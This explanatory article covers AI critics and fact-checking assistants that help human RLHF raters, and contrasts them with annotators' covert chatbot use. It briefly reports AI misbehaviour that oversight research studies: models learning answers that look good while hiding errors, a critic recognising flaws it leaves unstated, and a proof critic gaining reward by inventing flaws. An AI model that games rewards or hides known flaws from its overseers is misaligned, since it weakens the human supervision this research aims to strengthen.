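# Sanctioned AI assistance to human raters and covert chatbot use by annotators

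## What is the difference between approved AI help and covert chatbot use?

Developers of AI chatbots pay large numbers of people, interchangeably called raters, annotators or labelers, to judge, correct and write text for their models. Developers use this work to train a model or to test whether a new version is better than the old one. Some developers give raters an AI assistant, such as a model that points out mistakes in the answer under review. Other raters break the rules by consulting a chatbot of their own and submitting its opinion as theirs. The two practices can feel similar to the rater, but safety researchers have promoted supplied assistants for years as a way to keep human supervision workable, while companies dismiss people for using private ones.

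### What raters do

AI companies still use many human raters. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

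In the standard task, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks which answer is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still reduce such scales to a binary choice before training on them.

Other tasks take longer. Raters write critiques, which list what is wrong with an answer. In the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), hired code reviewers needed around fifty minutes for each critique. Raters also write example answers for a system to imitate, although Lambert says stronger AI models now produce most of these, while people concentrate on the hardest problems and on writing prompts. Raters may also draft grading criteria, or rubrics, which the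 data company Scale AI describes as checklists of the facts an answer should include, the reasoning steps that matter and the pitfalls to avoid.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' comparisons to train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train another network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would pick. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher.

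*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard form of the reward model's prediction:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is 50%, and if $y_1$ leads by two points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include how a rater reached a choice, so a choice made after ten minutes' thought has the same effect as one copied from a chatbot. Telling them apart requires some other record.

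Some ratings are used to test models, not to train them. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 statement in which Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". A bad rating used this way distorts a test result, and developers act on test results too.

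Checking a single rating afterwards is hard. Preference data typically have no "true label", as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, because two people may legitimately prefer different answers. The finished model's performance is also a late and noisy sign of how well any one rater worked. Where a question has a right answer, researchers can score raters against gold labels, which they treat as correct, but much of the time they have to trust the process that produced the rating.

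### Three raters, one pair of programs

A programming task from McAleese and colleagues illustrates the difference. A user wants a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer uses Python's `startswith()` method to check whether the path begins with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also begins that way, so the function opens a file it should refuse. A symbolic link, which is a kind of shortcut, can also lead from inside the directory to a file elsewhere. Suppose the rival answer is a longer program that resolves such links and then compares whole directory names, and three raters have to pick the better answer.

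Anna works alone. She reads both programs, tests them on a few ordinary paths, finds that both work, and prefers the `startswith()` version because it is shorter.

Ben sees the same pair, along with a critique from a model the developer trained for the purpose. The critique quotes the `startswith()` line and warns that a similarly named directory would pass the check. Ben creates such a directory, sees the function open the wrong file, and chooses the longer program. The developer's system stores the critique with his choice.

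Carla gets the pair of programs without an assistant, and the rules forbid her to use one. She pastes the whole task into a chatbot through her personal account and asks which program is better. The reply favours the longer one, so she selects it and moves on.

Ben has *sanctioned assistance*, which is AI help that the people running the data collection chose, gave to the rater and recorded. Carla's chatbot use is *covert use*, which means that the people running the data collection have not allowed it and do not know about it. The definitions depend on how a label was produced, regardless of its accuracy, so Carla's use is covert even though her label is identical to Ben's and better than Anna's honest one.

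| | Ben (sanctioned) | Carla (covert) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | The developer's | Carla's |
| Request to the model | Point out flaws in the code | Say which program is better |
| Record of the help | Stored with the label | None |
| Unassisted comparison | Yes, raters such as Anna | None; the developer counts Carla herself as unassisted |
| Rater's own judgement | He tested the warning | She passed on a verdict |

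A developer that picks the assistant can find out what mistakes it makes before anyone relies on it. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant bugs in code to measure how many the critic caught, and had people rate how often it reported problems that did not exist. Carla may use any version of any chatbot, including the model whose answers she is comparing. But an assistant the developer picks is not necessarily independent of the model being evaluated either. OpenAI's critic and the ChatGPT versions in the study were trained from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, and could well share blind spots.

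Approved help and covert use differ less in what the model is asked to do than the table suggests. OpenAI's critic comments on quoted passages and leaves the rating to the person. But in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking assistant and showed different groups of raters different parts of its output, which included search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Some groups saw the verdict, so a sanctioned assistant can give the rater an answer just as Carla's chatbot does. With the sanctioned assistant, though, the developer has chosen to show the verdict and can remove it.

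Researchers can study AI help when there is a record of it. McAleese and colleagues loaded the critic's comments into the contractors' response forms, which let them count the comments that contractors kept, deleted, reworded or added. To learn as much about Carla's chatbot use, the developer would need her chat history.

To measure the effect of help, researchers must know who received it, and they also need an unassisted group for comparison. Jain and colleagues ran one unassisted group alongside nine assisted ones, with different people in each. They had already collected unassisted ratings, but collected them again because raters' performance can vary with the time of day or week and with practice.

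Whether the rater still exercises judgement is the least clear-cut of the differences. Ben might have accepted the critique without testing it. If the critique had been wrong and his own view right, that would have been over-reliance, which means taking an AI's advice when one's own judgement would have served better. Carla might have read both programs carefully and used the chatbot only as a second opinion. Neither person's reasoning can be established from logs. How much the rater's own judgement matters depends on the rater's role, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) criticises the field for seldom making explicit. The paper distinguishes three roles for annotators, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. Someone who only applies the developer's rulebook can rely on a tool with little harm. But if the developer wants to know what Carla herself prefers, a chatbot's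 verdict doesn't provide that information.

Anna's ratings are only a comparison point. They show how people rate without help, which may differ considerably from what is right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without holding a settled opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

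### Where the two concerns came from

The idea behind Ben's assistant is about ten years old. Jain and colleagues trace the use of AI to assist human evaluation back to a 2016 paper on safety problems, and two better-known proposals followed in 2018. In *debate*, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In *recursive reward modelling*, people use models already trained with feedback to help them evaluate harder work. The motive was a weakness in RLHF. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) explains that if people cannot spot every bug in a codebase, a model may learn to produce answers that look good to them but contain the errors they miss. OpenAI tested AI assistance on summaries, showing one group eight model-written critiques for each summary and a control group none. Such methods are generally called *scalable oversight*. Google DeepMind uses the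 term *amplified oversight*, since "scalable" can also mean getting through more items.

Worry about people like Carla began with ChatGPT. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that between a third and a half of the workers on one paid summarising task had used a language model. Researchers were buying such work as a human gold standard for checking AI output, and hidden chatbot use defeats that purpose. The buyer could also have prompted the model directly and probably paid less. The problem has since reached the training of commercial chatbots. Cox (2026) found in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their work for using AI.

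Developers collect AI labels on purpose, so the labels themselves are not the objection. Lambert reports academic findings that AI-generated preference data perform about as well as human data. Jain and colleagues combine the two in a scheme they call *hybridisation*, which accepts the AI's rating where its confidence is high and sends the remaining items to people. The developer then knows which labels came from the AI and which from people. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and a smaller contract of about six weeks costs roughly $500,000. When Carla submits a chatbot's label as her own, the developer pays the human price for it without knowing that it came from an AI.

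### Cases in between

A good deal of everyday software falls somewhere between Ben's critique and Carla's chatbot, with grammar checkers and machine translation the most common examples. An internal document that Cox obtained bars contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects from using AI to review or to write feedback, "including Grammarly and AI translation". A reviewer who secretly tidies a comment with Grammarly breaks the same rule as one who has a chatbot write it. She picked the tool herself and left no record, as Carla did, but the judgement is her own. In a plain comparison a grammar checker hardly matters, because only the choice reaches the reward model. In a critique or a model answer, the wording is part of the training data, so the tool's phrasing is too. Translation can do more damage, because a rater who cannot read the original judges the translator's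 version, which may make a clumsy answer read smoothly.

Raters may see AI summaries in search results without asking for them. Fact-checking often involves searching the web, and even the unassisted raters in the trial by Jain and colleagues researched online. A search page may now open with an AI-written paragraph that states the answer, which is closer to showing a rater the assistant's verdict than to showing a list of links. The rater has broken no rule, and the developer has no record of the help. A team that wants a truly unassisted group has to block these summaries, or at least record when they appear.

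Some projects allow chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)*, which describes the making of a large preference dataset, reports that people working without a language model for fact-checking or specialist knowledge did worse than people and models together, especially on tasks with objective answers. Raters who use a chatbot with permission aren't breaking the rules, but permission alone doesn't create a record of the help. If raters can use any chatbot they like and nobody saves the exchanges, the developer knows that they had help but not which labels it affected, which model gave it or how much it influenced the result. Such help isn't covert, but it isn't sanctioned assistance in the full sense either. Asking raters to tick a box when they use a chatbot and name the model would provide some of the missing information, if they answer honestly.

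## How do AI critics help raters, and how much?

An AI critic looks for possible flaws in an answer, and the rater decides which are real. This helps only if checking a possible flaw is easier than finding it. In the `/safedir` example, Anna would have had to think of a directory with a similar name before she could test the program with one. Ben only had to create the directory that the critique described and run the program.

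### Why checking can be easier than searching

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) make this assumption explicit in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2022 announcement. They argue that people can supervise a model on hard tasks if criticism of an answer is easier to judge than the answer itself. They draw an analogy with complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need. A computer can often check a proposed solution quickly even when nobody knows a quick way to find one.

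In one of their test tasks, a logic problem called 3-SAT, the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A rater has to check every clause to confirm that the answer works, but needs to find only one false clause to show that it fails. If a critique names a false clause, the rater can check just that one. If the critic finds nothing, the rater must either check every clause or trust that the critic didn't miss an error.

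*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested how well people critique answers to exam questions, and how well they critique critiques. On mathematics questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, a small language model got 46% right. People who critiqued the model's answers reached 53%, and people who critiqued a critique reached 56%. On an English exam, with a larger model, people took about 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves but 15 minutes to critique a critique. However, people at the later stages also had more material to read, including the earlier attempts, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information.

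Criticisms are not always easy to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where judging one criticism may require answering economic questions that are just as hard. Even a precise claim about a few lines of code can take a long time to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about a later OpenAI code reviewer, Trębacz recalled comments that looked wrong at first but turned out to be right after an hour's investigation.

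### OpenAI's 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues chose a task that people already do well, summarising one aspect of a passage. In one example, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom. The critique corrected this to a video game, since the king was "Minecraft Steve". OpenAI's labelers wrote sample summaries and critiques and judged which critiques were helpful, and the model learned by imitating them.

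The experiment used three summaries for each question: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person included a deliberate flaw that would be hard to notice. Six labelers who had not seen the passage before each listed as many flaws as they could find in one of the summaries, either with or without help. Those with help saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

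| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labelers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Assisted labelers reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. The deliberate flaws helped test whether labelers were simply accepting bad suggestions. The people who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them, so they could check whether labelers had found those flaws. They also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. The last two rows of the table show the results. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed with assistance, so most of the extra ones were valid.

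Many of them were minor, however, and labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The model had also been trained on critiques by the same pool of labelers, so its critiques may partly have pointed out things that labelers would notice themselves when being careful. People need at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, and the researchers warn that the result might not hold for harder tasks.

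They also tested whether the model could explain all the flaws it could recognise. They had it write two answers to a question, then used two methods to pick the better one. The first used the model's own yes-or-no estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The second used its written critiques, with a person judging how serious the problems were. On summaries, the first method picked better answers, so the model could apparently recognise some bad answers without being able to say what was wrong with them. This difference, which they call the discriminator-critique gap, did not shrink in larger models.

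The gap would be a serious problem if a model detected a dangerous flaw and its critique left it out. Saunders and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation, that a model might detect the writing style of a careless labeler and predict errors without having found any. On two of their artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension, critiques did better than the yes-or-no estimate. McAleese and colleagues later ran a similar check on code by training classifiers to spot programs that contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that such a classifier is a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

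### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues extended this work from summaries to programming. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4, and most of its data came from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT, limited to replies that were mostly Python code. CriticGPT was trained with RLHF on comparisons between critiques, whereas the 2022 model had learned to imitate human critiques.

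Most of the training examples began with a contractor deliberately adding a bug to a program, a step the researchers call *tampering*. In their example, ChatGPT has written a function that makes a list of `n` separate empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but produces `n` references to a single list, so editing one entry changes them all. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

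Contractors had to make the bugs hard to detect, so they ran an existing critic on the altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler. The researchers twice replaced the critic with a newer one, so much of the later data contained bugs that an early CriticGPT had missed.

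Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the program, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem. The contractor also gave each critique an overall score. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than independent raters did.

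OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. This is ordinary RLHF with critiques in place of answers, so it has the usual weakness that raters may reward a critique that merely sounds right. The planted bug reduces this risk because the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention.

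Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that, without a known bug to refer to, contractors disagreed about critiques too often to produce a good reward model. Specialised training was also more efficient than building a bigger model. By a rough extrapolation, a critic without it would have needed about thirty times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT at catching planted bugs.

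### Thoroughness and invented problems

A critic can catch more bugs by making more claims, but more of those claims will be trivial or false. Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious, so that its comments were accurate but few. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure, *Force Sampling Beam Search*, which lets a developer choose the balance without retraining the critic. It works as follows:

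1. The program inserts the mark that opens a code quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions and keeps the best two.
3. The program opens another quotation at the end of each, and the critic writes four continuations of both. The reward model again keeps the best two, and the process runs for four rounds in all.
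4. From the 28 critiques written along the way, the program picks the one with the highest total of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages with comments, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each of them. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, while another has four comments and a score of 0.6. With a bonus of 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, and the shorter critique wins. With a bonus of 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.8, and the longer one wins.

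At the settings the researchers tried, CriticGPT wrote an average of two to five comments per critique, and most of their results use the setting that produces about four. They do not know which setting would produce the best training data, because collecting data and training a separate model for each one was too expensive.

### What CriticGPT achieved

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on two sets of programs, one with bugs that contractors had planted and one with natural ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had noticed and described. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but they differ from the mistakes models usually make. The natural errors are more realistic but easier to find, since a person had already caught each one. Neither set contains natural errors that raters had missed, which are the errors raters most need a critic to find.

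Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. The researchers think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

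The result for assisted reviewers is more relevant to human oversight. On natural errors, contractors preferred critiques by reviewers who had CriticGPT's help to those by unassisted reviewers in 60% of comparisons. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes this as people with help outperforming people without it 60% of the time. Equally good critiques would have split the vote evenly, so the advantage is real but moderate. The announcement's 63% figure is from a different comparison, in which CriticGPT beat ordinary ChatGPT as a critic.

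Reviewers using CriticGPT wrote considerably more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than those CriticGPT wrote alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though unassisted reviewers' critiques contained the fewest. The combination showed no advantage over CriticGPT alone in overall preference, because CriticGPT alone did at least as well against unassisted reviewers.

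Records of how reviewers used CriticGPT's comments help explain this. In this experiment, reviewers mostly filtered the comments. They often left one unchanged or deleted it, but less often reworded one or added their own. Deleting comments removes false alarms, but it doesn't catch bugs the model missed.

Assisted people did better than unassisted ones, but the model-only group shows that the model could account for the whole gain in thoroughness. Without that group, the study would have looked like a simple success for teamwork. The known bugs were just as important to the design, because contractors agreed with each other much more often on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. OpenAI did not release its data, but *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers other researchers problems in which experts have marked the errors, so they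 can test critics in a similar way.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT outside programming, on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first group included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, but they do show that a critic can direct raters to examples that deserve a second look.

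The researchers list several limits. The programs were short and fitted in one file, while a serious bug may be spread over many parts of a large project. CriticGPT often invented problems even after training reduced the rate. According to OpenAI's announcement, trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

### From better critiques to better training data

Most of these experiments measured how well people listed flaws, but raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers. The evidence that critics help with such comparisons is weaker. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help people compare answers, using the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques improved accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance, and the team switched to having people list flaws.

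McAleese and colleagues ran a stricter test with competition programming problems, where automated tests can establish which program works. Contractors saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques did not help significantly. The researchers had to generate many solutions to find pairs that people couldn't easily tell apart, and a critic that wrote a single critique could not spot the bugs in those solutions. They used an early critic without the search procedure, so a stronger one might do better. Still, of the tests with a known right answer, this one was closest to a rater's usual task.

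OpenAI also did not test whether critics lead to a better chatbot. The ideal experiment would train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would improve the chatbot. But they note that it might not, because a critic may lead many raters to make the same mistake, and consistent errors can do more harm in training than scattered ones.

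*Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closer to the missing experiment, although it measures only the effect on the reward model. Its annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve the same initial reward model, which scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer would need, and by 3.2 points with the full procedure, which added search engines and AI assistants.

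Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could reflect existing differences between the sets. The gain of 3.2 points is too large to explain that way. But the full procedure also required annotators to check facts with a search engine and had an AI assistant run code to see whether it worked, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from an AI's criticism and how much from looking things up. The rules also barred annotators from leaving the decision entirely to a language model. When the researchers let language models filter the data without people, the gain was 0.1 points.

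Critics also need to be compared with simpler kinds of help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged questions on subjects they probably knew no better than the model did. The more elaborate forms of assistance had no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

### Critics since 2024

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was beginning to build similar critics into its RLHF labelling. Its later article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), instead describes a code reviewer for software engineers and says that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. In OpenAI's tests, these abilities helped the new reviewer catch more critical problems with fewer false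 alarms.

OpenAI also changed its priorities. The 2024 study treated the balance between missed bugs and false alarms as an open question. For the new reviewer, OpenAI decided to accept more missed bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm costs another ten. A comment with an even chance of preventing an hour's damage is worth 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. A remark about style that is 90% likely to be right but would save only two minutes is worth 1.8 − 5 − 1, or about minus four minutes. The best policy is therefore to leave out many comments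 that are correct.

They recommend the opposite balance for automated checks that help train a code-writing model. These checks need no human attention, so they can be oversensitive. A critic for raters falls somewhere in between. Its output shapes training data, which is a reason to catch as many problems as possible, but a paid person has to read every comment.

By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change in OpenAI's internal repositories. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Engineers therefore found many comments worth acting on, but the figure does not measure accuracy, because an author can follow bad advice or ignore good advice. It also does not measure how much the reviewer adds, because there were no planted bugs and no comparison group working without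 it. Trębacz said in the talk that even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code that was not theirs, which is one reason OpenAI turned to evidence from daily use. Trębacz also reported early signs that engineers were relying on the reviewer too much.

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) tested a system that marks likely errors in a translation before a professional rater sees it. The finished ratings contained 1.6 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.5 when raters worked alone, and the time spent per error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Raters also agreed with each other more, but they had all started from the same marks, which would increase agreement even where the marks were wrong. When the system marked nothing, raters usually added nothing. The researchers conclude that the system rarely missed an error, but raters would also have added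 nothing if they had stopped looking.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, July 2026) reports a small study in which twelve experts scored teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons in view. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the videos a second time, since no comparison group rescored them without help. The researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, which could have moved those scores towards the AI's opinion. The study shares one strength with the CriticGPT study, because it also planted errors, in this case in the AI's advice. Experts tended to agree less with the false scores than with sound ones, although they did not reliably tell them apart.

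The Chinese company DeepSeek used critics to help experts grade mathematical proofs, and relied on the experts less over time. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model write several analyses of each proof so that human graders could start from a list of possible errors. Like Saunders and colleagues, they found that checking a reported error was easier than finding one. They also encountered invented errors, because during training the model could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while describing flaws that did not exist.

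Shao and colleagues responded by having experts grade the critic's analyses as well as the proofs, and by training a second checker on those grades. The critic then earned a high reward only if its score was right and the checker accepted its reasons. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the checker produced those quality ratings, so they are weaker evidence than new human grades would have been. Shao and colleagues then used models both to find flaws in proofs and to check those findings, and this process entirely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training.

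## When does approved AI help make raters worse?

Ben's critique of the `startswith()` program was correct, but approved assistants are sometimes wrong. Their help improves ratings only if it prevents more errors than it causes. In trials, raters usually do better with AI help than without it, but the AI alone often does better than raters who use it.

### Sending the hard cases to people

The fact-checking trial by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about green lakes, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The raters in the experiments had no such training and were hired through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The team asked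 them to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and they could search the web.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict. If 18 out of 30 usable runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.60.

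Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix to the paper), still below the AI's 87.7%. But the AI did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people.

Hybridisation takes advantage of this difference. The team used the human verdict on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, which brought accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. This is only 1.6 points higher than the AI alone because people decided only about one sentence in seven, though they were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences.

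Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on the same sentences, so the result may be slightly inflated. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which makes a fluke less likely.

However, hybridisation leaves people with the sentences on which their AI assistant is least reliable and on which they already outperform it.

### What to show the rater

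The team tested nine forms of help on these uncertain sentences, with about 70 people in each group. Eight showed raters some or all of the AI's output, from search results alone to the full report with the AI's confidence. The ninth showed two reports supporting opposite verdicts, as in a short debate.

Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences the AI judged incorrectly. If the assisted raters did significantly worse, they had relied on the AI too much. The table gives the results for five of the ten groups on the 280 sentences.

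| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

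The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%, though the paper doesn't state it. At 45%, raters with the near-complete report did worse than a coin toss when the report was wrong. Raters still over-relied on the AI when its confidence was added to this report, and when they saw the verdict and confidence without the reasoning. A wrong verdict on its own also seemed to lower accuracy, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

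Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters with this help did better when the AI was right and no worse when the AI was wrong. This may be because an AI can find good sources but draw the wrong conclusion from them, and a rater who sees only the sources can reach a different conclusion.

Raters learned in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes, and each report carried a notice that it could be misleading. The team also offered a bonus equal to the hourly wage to raters who got at least 80% right. Unassisted raters with the bonus did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Every form of AI assistance also made raters slower.

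A simple calculation shows why a persuasive assistant can do so much harm and still appear useful. Let $q$ be the share of items on which the assistant is right, $g$ the number of points by which it raises raters' accuracy on those items, and $l$ the number of points by which it lowers their accuracy on the rest. Help raises overall accuracy if

$$qg > (1-q)l$$

For the full report, with reasoning and verdicts, $q$ is 0.605, $g$ is about 15 and $l$ about 16. The gain is around 9 points and the loss around 6.5, so the net improvement is small and could be due to chance. If the AI were right on 95% of the items and raters reacted to it in the same way, the full report would raise accuracy by about 13 points, compared with less than 8 for the evidence alone. Jain and colleagues found that some of the more leading forms of help beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.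 But on those sentences the developer could use the AI's verdict directly, since it is more accurate than the verdicts of the raters who read it.

Raters did not over-rely on the AI when they saw two opposing reports, but the reports did not help them when the AI was right either. Raters may have ignored the reports. This was a weak test of debate because the reports contained twice as much text as the next-longest form of help, and the team had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

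### Practice changes the result

In a follow-up to the trial, a larger group of raters saw search results and evidence, and there were enough of them to give each sentence a reliable majority rating. These majorities were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Hybridisation with them reached 91.3% on the whole set, compared with 89.3% with unassisted raters.

That comparison mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of practice. The unassisted ratings came from the trial's first round, whereas many of the assisted raters could have taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed, and their last round suggests that it did so substantially. By then unassisted raters scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%. Hybridisation reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with those who saw the evidence, which is no real difference.

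The nine-way comparison ran at the same time as its own unassisted group, so its results show that evidence did help the less practised raters. Evidence stopped helping once raters had more experience. The full report, which included the AI's confidence, then became harmful, reducing individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A developer that tests an assistant on new raters and then leaves it in place for months could therefore end up with worse ratings than if it had removed the assistant. To detect this, the developer needs to keep the unassisted group running after launch.

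### Beyond fact-checking

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether these results extend to other kinds of work. The questions came from nine existing sets and covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents, and conversations in which an AI or a person might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people from Prolific answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

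Excluding one set that was too easy for the model, the model scored 68.9% and the human majority 49.9%. Hybridisation reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from chance. The main problem was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing perfectly between them could have gained almost nine points, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions to give to people. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Sending low-confidence items to people worked in fact-checking because the AI's confidence there tracked its accuracy, but this method offers little protection when the AI is confidently wrong.

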